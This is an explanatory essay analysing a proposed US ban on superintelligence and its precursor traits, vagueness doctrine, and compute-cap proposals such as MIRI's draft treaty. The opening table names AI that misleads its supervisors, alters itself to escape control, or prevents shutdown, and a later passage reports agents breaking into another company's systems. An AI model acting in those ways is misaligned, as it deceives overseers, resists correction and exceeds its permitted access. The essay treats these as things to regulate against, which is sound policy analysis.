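| Automating or greatly accelerating AI research | A coding agent that completes some research tasks alone | AI that runs a whole research programme without people |
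| Hacking into computers | A tool that security firms use to test their clients' defences | AI that breaks into well-defended systems without permission |
| Uplifting weapons design | A chatbot that teaches university chemistry well | AI that helps a novice far more than books and search engines do |
| Deceiving humans | A program that bluffs at poker | AI that systematically misleads the people supervising it |
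| Modifying its own functions | A spam filter that learns from its mistakes | AI that alters itself to escape human control |
| Subverting shutdown commands | An agent that restarts a program after a user closes it | AI that prevents its operators from switching it off |

In 2019, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook described Pluribus, a program that beat leading professionals at six-player poker, partly by bluffing. Training it took less than $150 of cloud computing, and it can only play poker. It has the capacity to deceive humans, but nobody thinks it could lead to superintelligence. If the bill treats every system with a listed trait as a precursor, as Schlangen's account suggests, it would ban Pluribus. If prosecutors also had to prove that the trait "could lead to" superintelligence in that particular system, Pluribus would be legal, but every trial would include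 an argument about the future of AI.

If the six traits are only examples, the phrase "could lead to" might also extend the ban to others, such as a good memory or the ability to learn a new skill from a few attempts. Courts usually read a general phrase in light of the examples beside it, so a judge would probably not read the ban as covering memory. A drafter could remove the doubt by making the list exhaustive and giving the department power to add to it.

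### Are today's models already illegal?

Schlangen argues that the bill would outlaw the AI that frontier companies are developing now, and cites the sponsors' press release of 23 September as evidence. In that release, the sponsors described today's models as able to hack into computers and to "automate research to build smarter AI". Those abilities are close to two of the six traits. A judge would give a press release little weight when interpreting a statute, but the sponsors would find it awkward to argue that they had meant something else.

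The companies' own figures are better evidence. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI completed 26% of its internal research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. A prosecutor could reasonably describe this as automating research, and could make a similar case from OpenAI's figures for the research tasks that its agents finish alone.

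The defence would point out that the trait is the capacity to automate the "process" of research, which could mean the whole process rather than a quarter of its tasks. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, similarly distinguishes delegating tasks to AI from automating them, and both from automating a whole process. He argues that people will keep doing the work that is hard to specify as a task, and so will remain a bottleneck. If a court accepted this reading, Anthropic's 26% would be lawful. But the bill also covers AI that can "greatly accelerate" research, and companies could use AI that way while people still made every important decision.

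The hacking trait is harder for the companies to avoid. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, which showed that a frontier model can get into another company's computers. A developer could argue that its model's safeguards normally prevent this, but several traits are reportedly defined by what a system is able to do. A safeguard can make a model less likely to use an ability without removing it.

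Supporters might answer that they want the ban to be this broad. Casar highlighted the precursor ban when he unveiled the bill, and in the sponsors' announcement he called for an immediate ban on AI "too powerful to control". Sanders's office pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each promised to stop or pause development if their safeguards could not keep up with a system, and complained that none had taken meaningful steps to keep that promise. On that view, a law that stopped companies at the present level would only hold them to their word. Banning dangerous traits before they appear in a superintelligence also makes sense for anyone who wants a wide safety margin.

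Other parts of the bill suggest that its drafters did not mean to outlaw all of today's best models permanently. Once the pause ends, companies could apply for a charter to build and sell advanced AI, according to Stan. A department to issue charters would have little purpose if almost every advanced model already had a forbidden trait. Courts try to avoid interpretations that leave part of a statute without effect, so a judge would have a reason to read the traits narrowly. The September summary also listed supervising the removal of dangerous capabilities among the department's tasks, which suggests that some systems with those capabilities could be repaired and kept.

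Even some people who favour strong regulation think the proposal is too broad. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) accepted that a temporary pause might be necessary and that the United States needs an AI agency, but he opposed a permanent ban by one country. He was responding to the September summary, which still included the word "match". Roll Call reported that the Alliance for Secure AI, a campaign group, praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously but asked for a more measured approach.

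If the sponsors want to stop AI at its present level, they could write that into the law directly. Some campaigners at PauseAI already ask for a halt at current capabilities, and Hernández considers them clearer than those who ask for a ban on superintelligence. A company can plan around a clear rule, even an unwelcome one, much more easily than around a list of traits that may already describe its products.

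### The pause on advanced AI

For the temporary pause, the bill's official summary defines advanced AI as systems trained with 10<sup>25</sup> or more operations, according to Stan. A company can calculate how many operations a training run will take before starting it. The limit is low by current standards, since outside researchers estimate that training GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about twice that many operations.

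The pause would begin as soon as the bill became law, but its end is less certain. It would finish when the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Government departments nearly always have vacancies, and a later Congress could prolong the pause by refusing to pay for staff. Companies would also have reason to dispute whether the rules were clear. A fixed end date, or a formal announcement by the department's secretary, would be easier to apply.

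After the pause, companies would have to submit their plans to the department before developing a system and get its approval before releasing one to the public. Seeing the plans early would give officials a chance to intervene before training, when a company can still change the project cheaply. Companies could also ask the department when they are unsure what the law allows.

### Developing, possessing, funding and deploying

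The bill would prohibit developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one precursor trait. It would cover deployment inside a company as well as sales to customers. This is sensible, because a law that applied only at release would miss a feedback loop that began inside a company.

The ban on possession goes much further. Anyone can download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights, and run it on their own computers. If the model could greatly accelerate AI research, thousands of universities, small firms and hobbyists might possess an illegal system. The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues avoids this by letting people keep existing models. Possession offences usually involve things that an owner can recognise, such as heroin or a machine gun, but a person can't tell from looking at a file of weights that the model can deceive people.

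A ban on possession would also create a problem for safety testing. A laboratory that finds a dangerous trait in a model already possesses the model, and it may need to keep it for months to study or remove the trait. A workable ban would have to exempt this work, with strict rules on security, because companies would otherwise have a reason not to test for dangerous traits.

"Funding" is also a broad term. It clearly covers an investor who pays for a project to build superintelligence, but it might also cover a pension fund that owns shares in Microsoft, or a customer whose subscription helps pay for the next model. Much would therefore depend on what each funder knew.

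Schlangen reports that the bill's criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. An engineer who knew that a model might well have a forbidden trait could therefore be guilty without being sure that it would. Companies' internal tests would be important evidence, and a company that published candid reports about its models' abilities would be giving prosecutors the evidence they need. A legislature could reduce the incentive to keep quiet by protecting companies that promptly report a forbidden trait.

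Individuals would face up to 20 years in prison. A company would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which usually means that a court dissolves it. In their September summary, Sanders and Casar compared the prison terms with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The federal offence of helping to develop an atomic weapon applies only to people who do so knowingly. Someone is unlikely to build such a weapon by accident, but an AI company might produce a forbidden trait while trying to make a better coding agent.

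### When is a criminal law too vague?

US courts can refuse to enforce a criminal law that is too vague, because the Constitution forbids the government to take away anyone's liberty without due process. The Supreme Court gave the classic explanation in *Grayned v. City of Rockford* (1972). People need fair notice of what the law forbids so they can avoid breaking it. The law must also give police, prosecutors and juries standards clear enough to keep them from punishing whomever they dislike.

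Richard Grayned joined about 200 people in a civil rights demonstration outside an Illinois high school. The city convicted him under an ordinance against making noise that "disturbs or tends to disturb" a school in session. The Court rejected his argument that nobody could tell how much noise was too much. It held that the words were clear enough in context, because people know roughly what disrupts a class, and added that nobody can expect mathematical certainty from language. A legislature can therefore use words of degree if their context gives them a reasonably clear meaning.

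*Johnson v. United States* (2015) reached the opposite result. Samuel Johnson had pleaded guilty to possessing a firearm as a convicted felon, normally punishable by up to ten years in prison. A federal statute raised the minimum to 15 years for people with three earlier convictions for violent felonies, including any crime that presented "a serious potential risk of physical injury". Earlier rulings required judges to ignore what the defendant had done and instead imagine an ordinary case of the crime and estimate how dangerous it would be.

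The Court found that judges had no reliable way to estimate the risk in an imaginary case, and that the statute did not make clear how much risk was enough. The Court had tried to clarify the clause in four earlier cases and failed, so it struck the clause down. It also rejected the argument that a vague law survives as long as some conduct clearly falls within it. But it added that laws may usually let a jury decide whether someone's real conduct created a substantial risk.

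The doctrine allows some crimes to be defined in very general terms. The Sherman Act of 1890 makes it a felony to restrain trade, and in *Nash v. United States* (1913) the Supreme Court rejected a claim that this was too vague. Justice Holmes replied that people often have to judge a matter of degree correctly or face punishment. However, judges have spent more than a century working out what the Sherman Act forbids, and a mistaken ruling on price-fixing does not put humanity at risk. Judges would have no comparable body of cases on superintelligence.

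### Which clauses could a court strike down?

The limit of 10<sup>25</sup> operations is safe from this kind of challenge. Engineers might disagree about how to count some of the computation, but a regulation could settle that.

A freestanding ban on traits that "could lead to" superintelligence would be the easiest to challenge. It has both defects the Court found in *Johnson*. Nobody can reliably estimate whether a trait leads to a technology that doesn't yet exist, and "could" doesn't indicate how likely the result has to be. The government would reply that jurors can examine a real model, whereas the judges in *Johnson* had to imagine a typical crime. That distinction is fair for a trait such as hacking, which experts can demonstrate in court, but it helps much less with a prediction about where the trait will lead.

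The definition based on disempowering humanity has a similar weakness. Jurors would know what the system had done in tests, but they would have to imagine what it could do to the whole world, with what equipment and against what resistance. The definition based on human performance is somewhat easier to defend because jurors could look at measurements, but they would have no list of domains and no way to decide what counts as "most". If a system beat the best specialists at practically everything, a court would probably uphold a conviction. The risk of arbitrary results is greatest for models that are superhuman at some tasks and poor at others, as all of today's best models are.

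Some of the listed traits are broad rather than vague. A ban on every program that can deceive people would be fairly easy to understand but absurdly broad. Breadth becomes a constitutional problem when a law makes so many people guilty that prosecutors can choose whom to charge. In *Papachristou v. City of Jacksonville* (1972), the Supreme Court struck down a vagrancy ordinance that covered "habitual loafers" and people strolling about without a lawful purpose, partly because the police could use it against almost anyone. If every frontier model had at least one of the traits, a president who disliked one AI company could likewise use the precursor ban against it.

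The recklessness requirement would help the government somewhat against a claim that the law is too vague. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), the Supreme Court observed that a law may be less vague if it punishes only people with a guilty state of mind. Such people have usually had some warning that they were doing wrong. But an engineer can consciously risk crossing a line only if there is some way to tell where the line is. The requirement works well for the hacking trait, since a company knows what its tests have found, but it does little to clarify "most domains".

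The Court also said in *Hoffman Estates* that it tolerates more vagueness in economic rules because businesses can study them in advance and ask officials what they mean. Frontier companies have large legal teams, and the new department could answer their questions. But the Court tolerates less vagueness when the penalty is criminal, and 20 years in prison is a severe penalty.

Judges can also save a vague law by narrowing it. In *Skilling v. United States* (2010), the Supreme Court limited the crime of depriving others of "honest services" to bribes and kickbacks, which everyone agreed the statute covered. A court could similarly limit the precursor ban to the most extreme examples of the six traits. That would save the ban but might still allow the gradual progress its sponsors fear, and companies would not know the limits until the case was over.

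Congress could avoid much of this by letting the department define the traits before anyone faced prosecution. Drug law offers a precedent. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court upheld a statute that lets the attorney general temporarily add a new drug to the list of controlled substances, which makes it a crime to manufacture or sell the drug. An AI department could publish a test for each trait and a score that a system must not reach. This would give companies fair notice, but the ban would cover dangerous systems only as well as the tests identified them.

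Some supporters of a ban might welcome some vagueness, because cautious companies that can't tell exactly where the limit is will stay well below it, which would effectively create a safety margin. But vagueness would have less effect on companies willing to risk a legal fight, and those are the companies supporters have most reason to worry about.

### Alex Sobel's bill in the United Kingdom

In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel put forward an Artificial Superintelligence Bill. Its second reading, the first chance for MPs to debate its general principles, was set for Friday 13 November 2026. Backbenchers' bills compete for a few hours on a limited number of Fridays. Few become law without the government's support, and ministers rejected Sobel's proposal. The government usually argues that existing regulators should oversee most AI where people use it, such as in hospitals and banks. Under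 that approach, regulators can deal with a faulty medical product, but nobody has clear authority to stop a training run.

MPs often introduce a bill with only a title and a sentence about its purpose, and publish the full text shortly before the debate. The title and purpose are enough to start an argument about superintelligence, but a British drafter would still face the same choices about "match", "exceed" and "most" as the American drafters.

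A vague definition would have different consequences in Britain, because judges there can't strike down an Act of Parliament. In *R v Rimmington* (2005), Lord Bingham said nobody should be punished under a law that doesn't make clear what it forbids. The European Convention on Human Rights contains a similar principle. If a court could not reconcile an Act with the Convention, it could declare them incompatible, but the Act would stay in force until Parliament or ministers changed it. British judges would therefore try hard to find a workable meaning for "superintelligence", as they did for "embryo" in the cloning case.

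## Would a cap on training compute work as the trigger?

A cap on training compute would be easy to apply, but compute is only a rough measure of danger. Before starting a training run, a company can estimate how many operations it will take, and officials can check the estimate against the company's chips. But engineers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations, so the models allowed under a fixed cap would become more capable every year. The most detailed proposal for a cap therefore also restricts research into better methods, which is much harder to define than a limit on operations.

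### Counting the operations

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. To predict the next token, the computer does about one multiplication and one addition for each weight, or parameter, in the model. Working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about twice as many operations again. That makes six operations per parameter for each token, an approximation that Kaplan and colleagues used in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020):

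training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A model with 30 billion parameters that trains on 5 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (3 × 10<sup>10</sup>) × (5 × 10<sup>12</sup>) = 9 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations. With 6 trillion tokens, it would take 1.08 × 10<sup>24</sup>. If the legal limit were 10<sup>24</sup>, the company could calculate before training how much text it could use and stay under the limit.

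Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula should include only those. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, and it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, close to the 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> that Scher and colleagues cite. Counting every parameter would give a figure about 18 times as high.

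An inspector can also estimate training compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time. For example, 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips running for 100 days at 40% of full speed perform about 3.4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A company that had used its chips this way could not plausibly report a tenth of that figure.

Lawmakers still have to specify which operations count. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in the George Washington Journal of Law & Technology, there is no agreed standard. Most published estimates cover only the final version of the first large training run and leave out test runs and later fine-tuning. The European Union's AI Act also counts fine-tuning and the computation used to generate artificial training data.

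### Why compute appeals to lawmakers

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would rather limit what models can do, but nobody can measure that before training. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* recommends limiting training compute instead, because developers can estimate it beforehand and so are unlikely to exceed a limit by accident.

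Large training runs also need thousands of scarce, expensive chips. That makes them hard to hide, and also means a high threshold would not affect most universities and small companies. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s.

Compute is also related to ability. When companies use the same methods and similar data, a larger training run predictably reduces a model's errors in predicting text. Useful or dangerous abilities rise less regularly with compute, but regularly enough to make it a reasonable proxy for them at any one time. It is much less reliable for comparing models from different years.

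### Thresholds already in law

Several laws already use training compute as a trigger, but they impose duties on companies and do not forbid the training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. According to AlgeriaTech's *Why 2 August 2026 Is the Real Enforcement Date*, a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or reasonably foreseeing that it will. It must then assess and reduce the model's risks and report serious incidents. The company can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can apply the same rules to models below the threshold.

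The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The EU postponed many of the Act's other requirements this year, but the National Law Review noted that the duties for general-purpose models stayed on schedule.

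California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Developers must publish information about these models and report critical safety incidents, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 after negotiations brought it closer to California's law, uses the same figure. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI also set its reporting threshold at 10<sup>26</sup>, until President Trump revoked it.

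A badly placed threshold does limited damage in laws like these, because a company with a harmless model only has to do some extra paperwork. Even so, experts and EU governments have asked for the EU's threshold to be updated. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that it reflected the technology of 2023, that tens of models would probably pass it within months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update.

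As companies spend more on computing, ordinary models pass the threshold in a disclosure law, which gives officials a reason to raise it. The threshold in a ban would need to fall over time, because better methods would make a dangerous model possible with less compute. Legislators therefore can't simply copy the number from a disclosure law into a ban.

### MIRI's draft treaty

The draft treaty Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 is the most detailed attempt to base a ban on compute. It defines superintelligence as AI so superhuman that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No inspector could safely test whether an AI meets this definition, and the similar definition in the Sanders–Casar bill has the same weakness.

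The treaty avoids the problem by requiring governments to presume that anyone who exceeds its training limits without permission from its technical body was trying to create superintelligence. Inspectors then only have to establish how much computation the developers used and whether they had permission, not what the system could do to humanity or what its developers wanted.

The law would presume that a company was trying to build superintelligence even if it had only trained a harmless translation model just above the limit. That is harsh, but the company would have known the limit and could have asked for an exception. The presumption would be harder to use in an American criminal trial, because the US Supreme Court held in *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979) that judges may not instruct jurors to presume a defendant's intent. Congress could avoid this problem by making it a crime to exceed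 the limit, whatever the developer intended.

The treaty sets three limits on training:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations.
- Nobody may use more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations for post-training. This limit is mainly for models that already exist, including many whose weights are public. People could keep using them but could not greatly improve them.
- Anyone who wants to use more than 10<sup>22</sup> operations needs approval beforehand.

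For runs that need approval, the developer would hand over its training code, give officials supervised access to its data, and estimate the total compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing before it began. Officials could examine copies of the model during training and order a pause if they saw worrying abilities or behaviour.

Inspectors would also check that the developer used only methods on an approved list. The list would cover model design, training procedures, and ways of selecting or generating data. A new technique would be illegal above 10<sup>22</sup> operations until officials added it. The technical body could exempt work such as medical AI, self-driving cars and safety testing, even above 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

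MIRI admits that these numbers are guesses. It compares choosing a limit to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, and concludes that the driver should brake hard. It set the main limit slightly below the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, at a level where a training run cost about $1 million. It also allowed for methods to improve during the one or two years it thought governments would need to bring a treaty into force.

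According to Scher and colleagues, between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations by mid-2025. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) gave a figure of about 30 models above 10<sup>25</sup> and kept the treaty's limits unchanged. The safety margin is therefore wide enough to forbid new training at a scale that dozens of existing models had already reached.

### Sixteen chips for two years

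The treaty would also require owners to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared facility, where inspectors could monitor it. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would break this rule by accident. Smaller groups of chips could go unmonitored because they would take too long to complete a forbidden training run.

An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers, a common format in AI training, so sixteen can perform about 1.58 × 10<sup>16</sup>. At that speed, 10<sup>24</sup> operations take about two years. Real training never keeps chips at full speed, but Scher and colleagues also arrive at two years by assuming that developers use 8-bit numbers, which doubles the chips' speed, and achieve half the theoretical maximum. On either calculation, the chips would reach the 10<sup>22</sup> threshold for approval in about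 a week.

A developer could try to get around the limit by using several small groups of chips. Fifty groups of 16 chips would cost about $25 million at 2025 prices and could finish a forbidden run in 15 days if they worked together without losing speed. The treaty counts chips as one group if they share a building, have fast connections or work on the same job. Inspectors would still have to find the fifty groups, and MIRI concedes that they probably couldn't reliably monitor groups as small as 16 chips.

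Better chips will make the limit harder to enforce. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the computing performance that a dollar buys has risen by 49% a year since 2023. If that continued for four years, the money that now buys 16 H100s would buy the equivalent of about 80. The treaty would still cover the newer chips, because it measures all chips against the H100, but many more people could afford to exceed the limit.

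The largest known data centre has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. At the rate that Scher and colleagues assume, it could reach the cap of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in about 11 minutes. Developers can't efficiently spread one short run over so many chips, but the cap is still far below what the industry can do.

### Aguirre's higher caps

Aguirre wants to permit tools and stop systems that combine autonomy, generality and intelligence. He would set the limit a thousand times higher. The appendixes to *Keep the Future Human* give an example that caps training at 10<sup>27</sup> operations and requires developers to register runs above 10<sup>25</sup>. A separate cap would limit a system in use to 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second, roughly the full speed of 100,000 H100 chips.

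| Operations | Time on 16 H100s | What happens above this figure |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>22</sup> | 1 week | MIRI's treaty requires inspectors' approval |
| 10<sup>23</sup> | 10 weeks | MIRI's treaty bans post-training |
| 10<sup>24</sup> | 2 years | MIRI's treaty bans all training |
| 10<sup>25</sup> | 20 years | The EU imposes safety duties, the Sanders–Casar bill pauses development, and Aguirre requires registration |
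| 10<sup>26</sup> | 200 years | California and New York require disclosure |
| 10<sup>27</sup> | 2,000 years | Aguirre bans training |

The gap between 10<sup>24</sup> and 10<sup>27</sup> partly reflects different aims. MIRI wants to keep new models below the best existing ones because it doesn't know how far beyond them the danger begins. Aguirre would let companies build more powerful models under licensing and strict liability, and use the cap as a final barrier. His approach would disrupt business less, but it relies more on regulators to recognise a dangerous model below the cap.

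Even a cap of 10<sup>27</sup> operations may no longer be far above the largest training runs. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. If the largest runs had grown at that rate since GPT-4, which took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, they would have passed Aguirre's cap in the second half of 2025. Companies seldom publish the figures, so outsiders can't be sure whether or when this happened.

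### How quickly a fixed cap loosens

Algorithmic progress lets a model reach the same ability with less training compute. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after four years a developer could do with 10<sup>24</sup> operations what once took 81 times as many. That is 8.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, about four times the estimated training compute of GPT-4. An unchanged cap would therefore permit much more capable models.

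Progress may be considerably faster than that. The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study of models released up to 2023, before reasoning models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of two to six times a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated about three times from the falling price of running models, after removing the effects of cheaper hardware and competition. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models of similar ability and found a median of about ten times, though comparisons ranged from two to 400.

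MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) used models from 2023 to 2025 to measure how fast the smallest training run that reached each level of ability had shrunk. The median reduction was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. MIRI expects about 20-fold for the coming year, with an 80% chance of a figure between two and 200. Anson Ho reviewed most of this evidence for Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* in February 2026, and his best guess was tenfold a year, with an 80% range of two to 50.

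| Yearly reduction in compute needed | What 10<sup>24</sup> operations could match after four years | Cap needed by then to hold ability constant |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> |
| 3-fold | 8.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 1.2 × 10<sup>22</sup> |
| 10-fold | 10<sup>28</sup> | 10<sup>20</sup> |
| 20-fold | 1.6 × 10<sup>29</sup> | 6 × 10<sup>18</sup> |

At Ho's rate, a legislature would have to lower the cap to 10<sup>20</sup> operations within four years to hold ability constant. One H100 can perform that many in 28 hours. Officials could not supervise every computer that powerful, and trying to would be very intrusive. One commenter on MIRI's explanation of its thresholds thought 10<sup>20</sup> operations might already be enough to build superintelligence, though most proposals for a cap assume it would take far more. The commenter concluded that a plan shouldn't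 depend on enforcing so low a limit.

All these estimates are uncertain, because companies rarely disclose their training compute and few models can be compared directly. Some developers also prepare models for particular benchmarks, which makes progress look faster than it is. For lawmakers, this uncertainty is nearly as big a problem as the speed of progress. Ho's range of two to 50 times a year means that after four years the cap could have loosened by a factor of anywhere from 16 to about six million.

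A cap might also slow the algorithmic progress that makes it less effective. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured efficiency gains to a few innovations that help large training runs much more than small ones. Replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer, now used in nearly all language models, accounted for 72% of the gains on a logarithmic scale. In experiments, the transformer was about six times as efficient as the LSTM at 10<sup>15</sup> operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. Extrapolating that trend to 10<sup>23</sup> operations makes it more than 20,000 times as efficient. If future innovations also need very large training runs to be useful, a cap would deprive developers of much of their benefit.

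This is a reason for some optimism about caps, but the researchers tested nothing above 10<sup>18</sup> operations, so the figure for 10<sup>23</sup> is a very long extrapolation. And 10<sup>23</sup> is below MIRI's main limit, so developers working under that limit would still get very large gains from innovations of this kind.

Estimates based on small models catching up with stronger ones may overstate the danger for another reason. Through distillation, a developer can copy an ability with little compute by training a small model on a stronger model's answers. This helps the small model match the stronger one but not surpass it. If a cap stopped everyone from building stronger models, small models might soon catch up with the strongest models of 2026 and then improve more slowly.

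### Computation that a cap could miss

Distillation would still weaken a cap, since developers could train smaller models to imitate the powerful ones that already exist. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's measured ability with 3% of the training compute. A developer could train a model with far fewer than 10<sup>24</sup> operations and still benefit from one trained with 10<sup>26</sup>.

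New York's legislature anticipated this. The version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from frontier models, if the compute for the distilled model cost more than $5 million. Aguirre would add the teacher's training compute to the student's. That closes the loophole when a company deliberately copies one model, but it is harder to apply to a model that learns from the web, where AI wrote a growing share of the text. Aguirre would not count the compute behind material that a person has significantly changed, so officials would have to judge how much editing was significant.

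Reinforcement learning also complicates the count. In this kind of post-training, a model attempts problems repeatedly, and the developer adjusts its weights to make successful attempts more likely. Suppose a model with 30 billion parameters makes 100 attempts at each of 100,000 problems and writes 10,000 tokens per attempt. Producing those attempts takes about 6 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations, at two per parameter for each token. If the developer then trains the model only on the best attempt at each problem, the training takes 1.8 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations. A rule that counted only the training would miss 97% of the computation.

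Even a good definition that includes the attempts can't make total compute a better guide to ability. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it put more effort into post-training a smaller model. GPT-5 was still more capable, so a cap set between the two amounts of compute would have banned GPT-4.5 and allowed the stronger model.

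Developers could also split a large project into pieces that each stay below the limit. One company might train a model with 9 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations and sell it to a second, which would improve it with another 9 × 10<sup>22</sup>, and so on. MIRI's treaty sets its post-training limit per run, so the drafters would need to specify that successive runs on the same model add up. Inspectors would at least see most of these steps, because each one above 10<sup>22</sup> needs approval. A rule that counts every previous run would be fairly easy to write, but it would require reliable records of a model's whole history, which may not exist for weights downloaded from the internet.

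A training cap doesn't limit inference compute, so the owner of a finished model can still run it for longer on each problem, run thousands of copies or improve the software around it. Better software alone greatly raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, for example. Aguirre's limit on operations per second would restrict the largest deployments. But 100,000 H100s can run a great many copies of a model, and it would be hard to decide whether copies in different data centres formed one system or several.

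Scher and colleagues left inference out of their main limits because, in August 2025, they judged that existing models were not obviously capable enough to bring superintelligence much closer just by running. They warned that once a model could do substantial AI research, governments would have to control its use as well as its training. OpenAI's agents now complete many research tasks unaided, which makes the 2025 judgement much less secure.

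### Compute as a filter

Sara Hooker, who then led the AI company Cohere's research lab, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that thresholds like those in the EU and the United States would probably fail to reduce risk. She thought the relationship between compute and risk was too uncertain and changing too fast, and that governments were overestimating how well anyone could predict what models could do at a given scale. She pointed to small models that beat much larger, older ones.

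Later evidence supports Hooker on this point. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020, but according to Ho, it scores substantially higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

Hooker recommended thresholds that change over time, along with other measures of risk. For example, a threshold could always cover the largest tenth of each year's models. This would work well for a law requiring safety reports, because the law would keep applying to the largest models as they grew. It would make little sense as a ban, because it would prohibit a tenth of each year's models however safe they were, and the limit would rise whenever companies spent more on compute.

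Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute thresholds in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), but for a more modest purpose than triggering a ban. Although they accepted that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk, they argued that it was the best available way to pick out models for closer attention, because officials can measure it early and outsiders can verify it. They wanted regulators to evaluate those models before deciding what restrictions they need. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* likewise recommends using compute as a filter for further scrutiny, with some way of updating the threshold.

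Hooker's examples are a weaker objection to a filter than to a ban. If a harmless model exceeds the threshold, the regulator can examine it and let the company continue. But the filter still misses small dangerous models, and it is useful only if the regulator can reliably judge the models it catches. MIRI chose a prohibition because it doesn't trust anyone to make that judgement yet. A low cap can stop dangerous models that no test would recognise, but it also stops many harmless ones.

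### Would restricting research repair the cap?

Scher and colleagues would restrict research because more computing and better methods both make AI more capable, so a limit on computing alone would leave developers free to improve their methods. Their treaty covers four kinds of work:

- improvements to training that would "significantly" raise general-purpose AI's ability towards superintelligence, or "dramatically" reduce the compute it needs
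- ways of training AI on scattered computers outside monitored facilities, or of evading the compute limits
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

A research division would sort this work into projects allowed under supervision and projects banned entirely. Governments would also have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing the banned research. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain legal as long as it did not advance general abilities.

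The restrictions could help even if they worked imperfectly. If they slowed algorithmic progress from tenfold a year to 1.5-fold, the cap would loosen by a factor of five over four years instead of 10,000. Officials could correct for that by occasionally lowering the cap, without supervising every powerful computer. Most researchers obey the law, and Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ only about 5,000 researchers. A ban on publishing would also stop one group's discovery from quickly helping all the others.

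But the restrictions bring back much of the vagueness that the compute cap was meant to avoid. "Significantly" and "dramatically" are standards, and applying them requires someone to predict a project's results, which can be hard. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017 and tested it mainly on translation, which looks like a permitted application, so an official reading the research proposal in 2016 could reasonably have approved it. But the transformer turned out to cut the compute needed for language models about sevenfold, by the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite.

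Data raises a similar problem. Ho thinks that much of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better training data, such as more carefully filtered text or exercises written by experts. If a company pays doctors to write clearer answers for a medical chatbot, those answers may also improve the model's general reasoning. A ban that ignored data would miss one of the main sources of progress, but including it could extend the ban to ordinary editing.

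The approved-methods list handles this better than the general prohibition. An inspector can compare the code for a training run with the list and reject anything not on it, without predicting where it would lead. Britain's current cloning law takes the same approach. But the list applies only above 10<sup>22</sup> operations, and researchers could test many new ideas below that. MIRI acknowledges that it is betting secret research won't make 10<sup>22</sup> operations enough to build superintelligence.

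The research division could also rule in advance. A chemist unsure whether a new way of training molecular models was legal could ask before starting, which is fairer than leaving the question to a jury. Over time, published rulings would make the boundary clearer. But the division could not publish its reasons in full if they explained a forbidden technique, so other researchers might learn the least from the most important rulings.

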